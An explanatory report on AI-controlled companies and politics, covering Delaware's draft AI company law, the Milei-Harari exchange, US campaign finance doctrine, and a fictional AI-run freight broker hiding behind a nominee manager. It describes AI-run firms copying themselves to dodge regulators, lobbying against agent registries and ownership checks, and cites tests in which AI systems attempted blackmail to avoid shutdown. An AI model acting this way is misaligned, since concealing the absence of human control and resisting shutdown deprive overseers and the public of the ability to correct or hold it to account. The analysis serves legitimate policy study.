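# Lobbying and Political Spending by AI-Controlled Companies

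## What is an AI-controlled company, and what would it want from politics?

An AI-controlled company is a legally registered company in which an AI system makes the important decisions and no human effectively directs the system, even if people are named on the company's papers. Any company can own property, sign contracts and sue. In the United States, companies can also hire lobbyists, join trade associations and pay for election advertising. An AI system could therefore decide which bills a company opposes and which candidates it supports, without being accountable to anyone.

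Political spending by AI-controlled companies is still largely hypothetical, but officials have begun proposing laws for such companies. In 2026 officials in Delaware drafted a statute for companies managed by an AI, and the president of Argentina proposed something similar for his country.

A company is AI-controlled if an AI makes its important decisions, regardless of who owns the shares or signs the forms. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet this definition, because people run them and direct their political spending. Neither does a bank that uses a lot of AI, as long as people there still make the important decisions.

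### Three forms

In the first form, a special statute lets an AI run the company openly. A forerunner is the law on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run themselves through blockchain software. Wyoming lets a DAO register as a type of limited liability company (LLC), and *The Decentralised Autonomous Organization* (2023) explains that either its members or an algorithm may manage it. The algorithm is a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. The statute therefore already allows a company without a human manager, although smart contracts fall far short of an AI agent that weighs options.

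The second form is an ordinary company with a nominee, a person listed as owner or manager who does not make the decisions. A corporation has to have such a person: *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, points out that Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. LLC law is looser. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites work by the legal scholars Bayern and LoPucki suggesting that loopholes may already let someone put software in charge of an LLC without a new statute or court ruling. An AI running an LLC might therefore not need a nominee, but it would probably use one anyway because banks and landlords expect to deal with a person.

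The third form can arise without anyone planning it. A firm has real human owners and officers, but over time they stop making the decisions. Arbel and colleagues write that AI agents at work already make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that handing over decisions is the whole point of delegation. The officers of such a firm still approve decisions, but they accept whatever the system recommends. The point at which the firm crosses into AI control is a matter of judgement. A reasonable test is whether anyone there could reject a recommendation on its merits, and sometimes does. This form is the hardest of the three to spot because nothing in the firm's paperwork changes when it stops passing that test.

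### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. By late 2025 a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) was working towards a regulatory sandbox for AI in corporate governance, meaning a supervised trial with some rules relaxed. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), followed on 2 June 2026.

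The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Its manager must be an AI agent, defined as software that makes decisions and acts towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Its owner, the "member", must be a single person or a single Delaware entity. The member contributes at least the minimum cash that the Secretary of State sets, and in return is not personally liable for the AIC's debts. The member loses this protection if the company is short of capital, if the member uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if the member lets it do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside its stated purpose. That purpose can be anything lawful except banking.

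For now, AICs would exist only inside the sandbox. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would admit each applicant for a test of up to 24 months. The committee could exempt applicants from particular state rules, but criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Officials could suspend a test and order the company dissolved.

The 36-page bill does not mention political spending. An AIC may do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its activities within its stated purpose, and a company in almost any trade could argue that this includes lobbying on the rules of that trade. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate attorney John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company."

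The disclosure rules are designed for commercial transactions. An AIC must tell a counterparty about the test before dealing with it, but a counterparty is an entity that enters into transactions with the AIC, so the requirement doesn't cover a legislator who meets its lobbyist. The legislator might still notice the company's name, which must contain "AIC" or the words it stands for.

An AIC is also not automatically an AI-controlled company in the sense used above. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the member can dissolve the company at will, retrain the agent and read any record the company keeps. A member who uses those powers is directing the company, unlike one who collects the distributions and never looks at what it does. The public record would be the same in both cases, and it might not name a human, because the member named on the certificate of formation can be an LLC.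 The draft does provide for a human "member representative", but that person's details go to the registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for the company, and the certificate may not include them.

John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, make a serious argument for this approach in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They write that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from running a company today, so a ban would fail and the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They think it would be better to give the agent a legal form with capital behind it and a log of what it did. Both have a stake in the outcome. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the state's AI commission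 that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to revenue.

The legislature has not taken up the bill, and a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware that it would not do so before 2027. In October 2026 a congressional committee raised questions about it (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still described it in mid-November as a proposal under consideration. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reported in December that it had cleared a subcommittee. Passage would require three-fifths of each house, and the act would expire after 36 months unless lawmakers extended it.

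### Argentina, Harari and Milei

Argentina's version is more ambitious and less developed. In June 2026, President Javier Milei proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times. AI agents would operate these companies, which would have limited liability like any other. At that point, the proposal was a plan to adapt the country's company law. No country had yet implemented a comprehensive framework of this kind, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

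The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered in the same newspaper that an AI might take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten off a human executive, because a court cannot jail an AI. He worried more about the political effects, and warned that a country that recognises such companies could become an "AI state". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes his description of this as "a country whose people could in effect be ruled by non-human corporations". Campaign donations are the most obvious route from legal recognition to that kind of rule, because a company that can own money can give it to the politicians who write the rules for companies.

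Milei replied to Harari on 18 June in an official communiqué, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Milei, 2026). He argued that legal personhood gathers a firm's assets where creditors and courts can reach them, so the case for it is stronger if AI-run firms are riskier. These firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. Milei also pointed out what looks like an inconsistency in Harari's argument. Harari had said both that AI cannot be punished and that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since bankruptcy would be its death. If the second claim is right, fines and dissolution should deter an AI rather well. On political domination, Milei argued that only states hold a monopoly of power, and that the Dutch East India Company, Harari's historical example, could abuse people because a state had lent it armies and territory.

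The reply never mentions lobbying or donations, and the only election in it is from an Isaac Asimov story about a candidate who may be a robot. This omission matters because Milei's whole answer relies on penalties to deter offences, and a company that lobbies within the rules commits no offence. If the law treats an AI company just as it treats an ordinary one, as Milei promises, the AI company would also have an ordinary company's political rights, including whatever protection the US Constitution gives to corporate speech.

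### Machine corporations and A-corps

Two groups of researchers have examined the dispute in more detail and reached opposite conclusions. The first is Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that almost any rights for AI, including the "looming creation of machine-only corporations", lead step by step to the disempowerment of humans. They call such companies machine corporations, or M-corps.

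Part of their case is a more precise version of Harari's point about prison. According to Markovic, an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an offence would earn $3 million, the chance of getting caught is one in five and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so the M-corp would expect to gain $1 million. A human manager would also face a one-in-five chance of prosecution, which would deter most people.

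AI-controlled companies can also copy themselves, which human-run companies cannot do. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Dissolving one company then does little to stop the group. Official records might not show that the companies are related. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an AI agent can currently create other agents, including copies that continue independently, "with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts".

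Copying also matters for politics because many political institutions treat each company as a separate participant. A cap on donations applies per donor, a trade association may give each member a vote, and an agency that receives 300 letters from 300 companies tends to read them as 300 opinions. These practices depend on companies being a nuisance to set up and having separate interests, and neither is true if one system runs them all.

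Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, share the worry about copies, but they propose AI-run companies as a solution. When a swarm of agents causes harm, they argue, it is hard to identify which AI did it and who is behind it. Under their proposal, humans would own each "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate linked to identifiable human owners, and a contract or payment would count as the company's act only with that certificate.

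The argument about copies is economic. AIs need resources to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds them. An AI that controls an A-corp therefore has good reason to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals, because any others would spend the money on something else. Over time, each A-corp should become a stable unit with coherent aims, which the law can influence by threatening its assets. This argument does not depend on the AI being conscious.

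Which side is right depends on whether a penalty would take away something the AI cares about losing. Arbel and colleagues have the stronger argument if the company's assets stay where they are until judgment, but Hoel and Aguirre do if a sister company can take them over within hours. Neither side has evidence from working AI-controlled companies.

Arbel and colleagues also discuss "AI oligarchy" and the gradual disempowerment of humans among the objections at the end of their article. In their design, every A-corp has identifiable human owners, and courts can take its property. These features help against an A-corp that bribes an official but do much less against one that spends lawfully, since the AI manager may use the certificate for any lawful action. Stable and coherent goals, which make an A-corp easier to govern, would also make it a more patient lobbyist than most human firms, whose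 priorities tend to change with the chief executive.

### Three ways to spend, and an example

Most of what follows depends on three terms. A *contribution* is money or anything else of value given to a candidate, party or political committee, which then controls it. An *independent expenditure* pays for a message that expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign, so the spender keeps control of the money and the message. *Lobbying* is paid contact with legislators or officials to influence law or policy, along with preparatory work such as doing research, drafting amendments and listing whom to call. It takes place whether or not there is an election and continues whoever wins.

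A fictional company will make these concrete. Pellworth Freight LLC, formed in Delaware, matches cargo with trucks and takes a fee on each load. An AI system sets its prices, chooses its contractors and decides what to do with the profits. The manager named in its papers is a real person who draws a modest salary, signs whatever documents arrive and has never overruled the system. Pellworth is therefore a company of the second form, with a nominee as its manager. It is profitable and sets aside $10 million a year for politics.

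If Pellworth gives a state candidate $5,000, that is a contribution. If it buys radio advertisements urging people to vote against a senator, without coordinating them with the senator's opponent, that is an independent expenditure. If it pays a Washington firm to talk to the staff of a transport committee, that is lobbying. In each case, the recipient cannot tell from the payment alone that no human chose to make it.

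### What it would want

Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2016 that a hostile AI would lobby, but an AI would not need to be hostile to have a reason to. Companies lobby because laws affect their profits and survival, and an AI that pursues almost any long-term goal through a company needs the company to survive. Arbel and colleagues provide some experimental support for the survival motive, citing tests in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Nobody has observed an AI-controlled company pursuing a political programme. The aims below are inferences from what would be in its interest, and an AI trained to defer to people might pursue none of them.

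Pellworth's first political goal would be to prevent a registry of AI agents. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor through an identifier like a licence plate. Arbel and colleagues, who agree with them on little else, also propose a registry. Under either version, Pellworth would have to say who supervises its system, and it could not answer truthfully without harming itself.

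Pellworth would also want weak checks on ownership, for much the same reason. The *beneficial owner* of a company is the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. A rule that requires companies to name that person, and someone to verify the name, directly threatens a nominee arrangement. A higher threshold, a later start date or an exemption for firms of its size would be enough to protect Pellworth, without it having to oppose such rules outright.

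Pellworth might also want legal standing for AI. A nominee is a weak point, because nominees can quit, die, talk to reporters or start making their own decisions. A statute like Delaware's draft, but permanent and with fewer conditions, would let Pellworth do without one. This is probably its hardest aim to pursue openly. In a June 2026 poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute campaigns against AI personhood, but the poll was not its own and the gap is large. A sensible lobbyist would avoid the word "personhood" and talk about innovation and limited liability.

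The last of the four is slow enforcement, which in practice means small budgets for the agencies that investigate companies, long appeals and high standards of proof. Delay helps any defendant, but it especially helps one that can set up a successor company while the case continues.

The other two forms would want somewhat different things. A company openly run by AI has already given up its secrecy, so a registry would do it little harm and might even hurt competitors that hide. It would be most concerned about the expiry date on its own statute. A firm whose people have merely stopped making decisions would mostly want whatever its industry wants, because its AI inherited the firm's existing political programme.

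Pellworth would also want what any freight broker wants on diesel taxes, drivers' hours and who pays when a load goes missing. The four special aims might take up a small part of the $10 million, and a congressional aide reading its list of issues could easily see nothing but trucking.

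## May a company run by AI legally spend money on politics?

Current US law mostly allows a company run by AI to spend money on politics. A company formed and based in the United States may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, and no federal rule requires a human to make the decision. Like every corporation, it may not give money to candidates for federal office. No court has ruled on political spending by an AI-controlled company, so it is unclear whether a legislature could forbid it.

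### What any company may spend

The modern law on corporate political spending began with a dispute over a Massachusetts income tax. In 1976 two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to pay for publicity against a ballot proposal to allow a graduated tax. State law made it a crime for a company to spend money on a ballot question unless the question materially affected its business, and it declared that questions solely about taxing individuals never did. A company that broke the law risked a $50,000 fine, and its officers a year in prison. The state's highest court upheld the law, reasoning that a corporation's right to speak extends only as far as its business interests.

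The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling, five to four, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the state court should have asked whether the statute suppressed speech that the First Amendment protects, not which rights corporations have. He added that the worth of speech for informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". That statement would greatly help an AI-controlled company argue that the First Amendment protects its political speech.

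*Bellotti* was about a ballot question, and a footnote suggested that Congress might still be able to stop companies from spending on candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that suggestion in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it and show it on cable during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for this. Justice Anthony Kennedy, again writing for a majority of five, held that independent expenditures do not corrupt politicians or appear to, because nobody arranges them with the candidate. The Court also overruled *Austin*, a 1990 decision that had let states restrict corporate election spending on the theory that corporate wealth distorts debate. It upheld the disclosure rules and repeated that corporations have a right to petition legislatures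 and agencies, which protects lobbying. After the decision, 23 states dropped their limits on corporate independent expenditures, according to *Dependence Corruption and Democracy*.

Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow wanted to raise large sums from individuals and spend them only on independent expenditures, but federal law capped each donor at $5,000 a year. The judges reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that makes only independent expenditures, and they struck down the cap for such groups. That summer the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, advised that companies and unions could also give to these groups without limit. The groups are now known as super PACs. Pellworth, the fictional freight broker, could give one its entire $10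 million.

Corporations may not, however, contribute directly to federal candidates. Congress first banned these contributions in 1907, the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2003 even for a nonprofit advocacy group, and *Citizens United* left the ban in place. Many states allow companies to give to candidates for state office, usually up to a cap.

Whether the federal ban applies to Pellworth, an LLC, depends on how it is taxed. If it has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the FEC treats it as one and it may not contribute. If it is taxed as a partnership, or has a single human owner and has not opted for corporate tax, it can contribute, but the gift counts against its owners' personal limits. An AI therefore could not use Pellworth to give a senator more than its human owners could give personally. The nominee also could not give the company's money as a personal gift. That would make the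 nominee a straw donor, someone who gives another's money under their own name, which is a crime no matter whose idea it was.

### The ban on foreign nationals

Federal law does exclude one group of spenders because of who they are. Under 52 U.S.C. 30121, a "foreign national" may not make contributions or independent expenditures in any federal, state or local election. The term covers individuals who are neither US citizens or nationals nor permanent residents. It also covers foreign governments, foreign political parties, and companies organised under foreign law or with their principal place of business abroad.

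The leading case on the ban is *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to contribute to candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama. A three-judge federal court ruled against him in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. He held that the government may exclude foreign citizens from the activities of democratic self-government, including spending money to influence how voters choose their officials. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012 without an opinion. Kavanaugh read the statute as leaving foreign nationals free to speak about issues, and he did not decide whether Congress could extend the ban to permanent residents.

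A regulation, 11 CFR 110.20(i), extends the ban to decisions made inside a company. A foreign national may not direct, control or "directly or indirectly participate in the decision-making process" of any organisation about its election spending. This is the closest federal election law comes to a rule about who may make spending decisions, and at first sight it seems well suited to AI.

The ban on foreign nationals taking part in a company's political spending decisions does not cover an AI. An AI is not a foreign government, party or company, so it could be a foreign national only if it were an "individual" without US citizenship. Courts normally read "individual" to mean a human being, as a federal appeals court did in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) when it refused to let an AI be named as the inventor on a patent. The regulation also does not require an American to take part in the decision,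 so a company complies with the text even if no human takes part.

The software's country of origin probably makes no difference either. Suppose Pellworth runs on a model that a Chinese laboratory released for anyone to download. The laboratory knows nothing about Pellworth's spending, and supplying a general tool is very different from taking part in a decision. The answer might change if the laboratory had trained the model to favour particular candidates or could still steer it remotely, because the word "indirectly" gives the FEC some room to count that as taking part. Neither the FEC nor a court has tested how far the word extends.

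How the ban applies depends mainly on where the company comes from. Suppose Pellworth, which was formed in Delaware and has American owners, has an office in Columbus, Ohio. It is a domestic company, and the ban does not apply to it. The only doubt concerns its principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court defined this as the place where a company's officers direct and coordinate its activities. Nobody has had to decide where that is for a company directed by software in a foreign data centre.

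Now suppose a Canadian living in Toronto buys Pellworth. It remains a domestic company, because the definition depends on where a company is organised and based, not on who owns it. But the new owner may not take part in its election decisions, and the FEC's advisory opinions require that the money come from the company's American earnings, not from its foreign parent. In 2019 the FEC fined American Pacific International Capital, a California company with Chinese owners, $550,000 over $1.3 million in donations to a super PAC, because foreign nationals had helped decide to make them.

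In the advisory opinions, the FEC approved such spending on the understanding that US citizens or permanent residents would make the decisions. At Pellworth, an AI makes them instead. A Canadian owner who never gives the system an instruction seems not to be participating in those decisions, while one who tells it to "support candidates who will cut freight regulation" plainly is. It is harder to classify an owner who sets a general goal, such as long-term profit, from which the system works out a political programme by itself. The safest reading for the FEC would be that an owner participates indirectly if they can change the system's goals and know that it spends on elections, but the FEC has never said so.

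The law is clearest for a company registered in the Marshall Islands, like the ones Hoel and Aguirre imagine. It is a foreign national even if all its owners are American, so it may not spend money on any candidate election in the United States. It might still pay for ads about a ballot measure, because the FEC has interpreted the federal ban as excluding most ballot measures, though some states have their own bans. It could also lobby, because the federal ban covers only election money.

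If the Marshall Islands company owned a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary would be in the same position as Pellworth under its Canadian owner. Using AI could count against the subsidiary if one system ran both companies. The FEC could argue that the foreign parent acts only through that system and therefore participates in every decision the system makes for the subsidiary. This looks like the most promising way to apply the existing ban to an AI, and it depends on the AI being an agent of a foreign company, regardless of the AI's own status.

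### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed laws declaring that an AI is not a legal person, though these may not settle the matter. Idaho was first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). All three laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

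The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The same list includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Laws like this are partly a response to the campaign to give rivers legal rights, and have little to do with companies. A Washington State legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave rights to the Snohomish River, and bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied Utah's list. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that those three bills were pending, as was a lawsuit in which the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that Utah's law violates the separation of powers.

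Tennessee joined the group in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software and any machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors had companies in mind, since the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI-powered robots appointed as chief executives. But in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, "person" still includes "a corporation, firm, company, or association".

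Such laws are therefore unlikely to affect an AI-controlled company. Pellworth is a legal person because it is an LLC. It owns the bank account and signs the contract with the radio station, and *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* protect its political speech. Its AI uses those rights without having any of its own, so no official has to decide whether the AI is a person. Pellworth has named a human as its manager, but a law like Tennessee's could matter more to a company that wanted to name an AI openly, if the state's company law requires a manager to be a person.

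A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would forbid an AI to "be designated, appointed, or serve as" an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, and require anyone who owns or operates an AI system to keep "proper oversight and control" wherever its outputs could affect people's welfare or property.

The word "serve" could cover Pellworth, whose AI does a manager's work without the title. But the only consequence under that section is that the appointment is void, and Pellworth never appointed its AI to anything. A failure of oversight could count as negligence, but somebody would have to suffer harm and sue, and it is hard to see how that would work for a political advertisement. Ohio might also have little power over who manages a Delaware LLC with an office in Columbus, because American courts generally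 apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management.

The Ohio bill has not become law. It was still in committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that legislators would probably miss their December deadline. Oklahoma's personhood bill passed the state's House by 94 to 2 in March but went no further, and LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists its last action on 21 April. Its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas on AI in a later session, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

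### Could a legislature forbid the spending?

Congress already bans political contributions from all corporations, and a state that allows corporate contributions could exclude AI-controlled companies without much constitutional risk.

Independent expenditures are much harder to limit. A law that limits them must survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In *Citizens United*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected three such interests: preventing corruption, protecting shareholders who disagree with the message, and stopping corporate wealth from distorting debate. It expressly left open a fourth, preventing foreign influence, and *Bluman* later accepted a version of it. A legislature's best argument would therefore be that elections exist so that the people can govern themselves, and that an AI is not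 one of the people.

Whether that argument would win depends on why companies have speech rights, and the Court has given two reasons. One is that a company is a group of people. Kennedy wrote that Congress may not punish "citizens, or associations of citizens" for political speech, and on this view Pellworth speaks for its owners. Its owners have no say in the message, but the Court has never required that they have one, and it protected even corporations with a single shareholder. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, found it hard to say who is speaking when a business corporation buys a political advertisement. He doubted that it was the customers, employees or shareholders, and thought the officers and directors perhaps had the best claim, though they have none at an AI-controlled company.

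The idea that a company is an association of citizens therefore gets weaker as humans play a smaller part in it. Center for American Progress' *Citizens United Gave Corporations, But Not Their Boards, the Authority To Spend* argues that the right to spend on politics belongs to US-citizen shareholders, and that boards have been using it without the shareholders' authority. If a court agreed, an AI manager would need the owners' approval before spending anything on politics. A company with no human owners, perhaps because a chain of entities owned one another, would have no citizens to form an association.

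The other reason is that the public has an interest in hearing speech wherever it comes from. *Bellotti* relied on this reasoning, which applies almost as strongly when AI runs the company. Justice Byron White objected in that case that corporate speech deserves less protection because it is not the product of individual choice. The U.S. Supreme Court replied in a footnote that none of its decisions supported this idea, which would apply equally to newspaper editorials. A voter who hears Pellworth's radio advertisement about a senator's record learns the same facts whether or not a human ordered it.

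*Siri-ously?* (Massaro and Norton, 2016) found that free speech doctrine puts up "surprisingly few barriers" to protecting the speech of a machine, even one with no identifiable human creator behind it. *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, a follow-up they wrote with Margot Kaminski, attributes this to a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of the doctrine. The 2016 article adds that concern for human listeners can justify regulating machine speakers as well as protecting them, and that the prospect of protecting machine speech may be a reason to rethink the doctrine. For Pellworth, the concern for listeners supports requiring that voters be told who is behind an advertisement more than it supports a ban, since a ban leaves listeners with less information.

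Others try to trace the protection back to people. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that current AI programs have no constitutional rights, but argue that the rights of their creators, and especially of their users, may protect what the programs produce. This argument fits Pellworth less well than it fits a person who asks a chatbot a question, because Pellworth's AI has no user in that sense. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, leaves open whether AI has rights of its own and likewise looks for effects on human speakers or audiences. A ban on Pellworth's advertisements would certainly affect a human audience.

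Salib (2024), a co-author of the A-corp proposal, takes the opposite position, that AI output is not protected speech. He warns that the consequences of protecting it "could be dire", with AI safety rules among the laws at risk. But his argument, like most of this literature, concerns words that an AI generates. Pellworth might hire a human copywriter and a human actor, so that the AI only chose the target and paid the bill. A court could agree with Salib about AI output and still have to decide whether the purchase was protected.

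Another argument is that courts should stop treating companies as full holders of constitutional rights. On this view, *Citizens United* gave companies essentially the same political speech rights as human beings, which made sense, if it ever did, only while humans ran them. Once software can own and operate a business without oversight, the argument goes, giving corporations equal rights hands part of the political process to algorithms. Ending that treatment would address the root of the problem, but it would require the Supreme Court to retreat from a position it has held since 1978. It would also affect ordinary companies unless the Court could distinguish them from AI-run ones.

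Judges have so far addressed only related questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI. She wrote only for herself and did not answer the question. In a 2025 ruling at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

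*Bluman* shows that listeners' interest in hearing speech does not always protect it. Many New Yorkers might have liked to read Bluman's flyers, but the court upheld the ban because he was outside the political community. An AI is outside it too. However, Kavanaugh counted American corporations as members of that community, along with minors, who cannot vote either. A Delaware company run by AI could quote that passage, and a government lawyer would have to reply that Kavanaugh assumed the corporations were made up of Americans. That reply seems strongest against a company with no human owners and much weaker against Pellworth, whose American owners have merely stopped paying attention.

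Kennedy's opinion also weighs against Delaware making abstention from politics a condition of becoming an Artificial Intelligence Company. It quotes with approval the rule that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in return for advantages such as limited liability. In *Bellotti*, the Court had already rejected the idea that corporations have only the rights a state grants them, which Montana and Hawaii are trying to revive in another form through the corporate-powers approach.

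Any ban would also need a workable definition of an AI-run company. An agency would have to distinguish firms whose officers approve whatever the system recommends from firms whose officers still decide for themselves. This would require examining how a company decided to speak, and the agency would have to finish before the election for the ban to have much effect. Kennedy objected to the old federal rules partly because they were so complex that a cautious speaker had to ask the FEC's permission first. Human-run companies that use AI to plan their advertising would make the same complaint and have a fair chance of winning.

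## How do lobbying and trade associations turn money into influence?

Companies that lobby turn money into influence mainly by paying people who can get meetings with legislators and officials and who do work that those legislators and officials have no time for. A trade association, whose members are companies in the same industry, does the same in the industry's name. An AI-controlled company could use both. Its AI could do much of the reading and writing itself, but the company would have to hire or persuade people at several points.

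### What it costs

Companies, associations and other groups reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, up 15.9% from 2024, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. About 14,000 lobbyists worked for 20,000 clients, at an average of roughly $265,000 per client. The total for 2026 had reached $4.33 billion before any fourth-quarter reports were filed. A little over half of the 2025 money, $2.84 billion, went to outside lobbying firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). The rest mostly paid for in-house staff.

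The biggest spenders on lobbying are associations. The US Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million in 2025 and the National Association of Realtors spent $55.3 million, according to Legis1. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta spent $26.3 million, more than any other company, and that the next biggest spenders among technology firms were Amazon with $17.9 million and Alphabet with $13.1 million.

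AI developers, whose lobbying is directed by people, spend less, but their budgets are growing fast. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which counts somewhat differently, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those three months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

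A typical client pays an outside firm somewhere between $10,000 and $20,000 a month. LegiStorm's *Top 100 Lobbying Firms of 2025* gives the median contract at each firm, and most fall between $30,000 and $60,000. The firms' revenues and client numbers suggest that these are quarterly figures. Firms close to the president charge more: the median is $80,000 at Ballard Partners and $105,000 at Miller Strategies. At the cheap end, the firm Lobbyit advertises federal advocacy from $2,500 a month in *How Much Does a Government Relations Firm Cost?*

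### From a bill to a rule

Suppose a bill in the House of Representatives would require every licensed freight broker to name a person who supervises its automated systems and can overrule them. Pellworth, the fictional broker run by an AI behind a nominee, could not truthfully name anyone.

Lobbying starts when someone notices the bill, works out how it would affect the company and decides what to ask for. Pellworth's AI can read every bill introduced in Congress, so it needs no human for this. It might decide that defeating the bill would be too hard and instead ask for an exemption for brokers with revenue below a certain level.

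Next, Pellworth needs lobbyists. In-house staff know the business, but they take time to recruit and may have few contacts. An outside firm already has contacts and can start within days. Either way, Pellworth has to hire people. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) explains that federal disclosure law defines a lobbyist as an "individual", and congressional staff expect to deal with a person. An outside firm's partners have to accept Pellworth as a client. They will check whether it conflicts with their other clients and will probably want to talk to whoever runs it, which means the nominee.

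The lobbyists then ask for meetings, usually with a legislator's staff. Personal ties matter a great deal. Federal lobbying revenue at Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner hunts with Donald Trump Jr., rose from $70,000 in 2024 to more than $22 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A newcomer can quickly hire lobbyists with such ties. Sludge (2026) found that new clients paid $145 million in 2025 to six firms led by Trump fundraisers or former staffers.

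At the meetings, lobbyists give the office material it can use, such as a one-page summary, an estimate of what the bill would cost brokers in the district, or the text of an amendment. The AI could write all of these, but a staff member has to read them and trust them enough to show their boss, and only a legislator can offer the amendment.

The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills die. The committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it. The lobbyists count likely votes, suggest witnesses and questions, and watch for changes to the text. If the exemption meets opposition, they negotiate, perhaps accepting a lower revenue limit in return for a later start date. Software can help count votes, but the lobbyists have to persuade the members and their staff.

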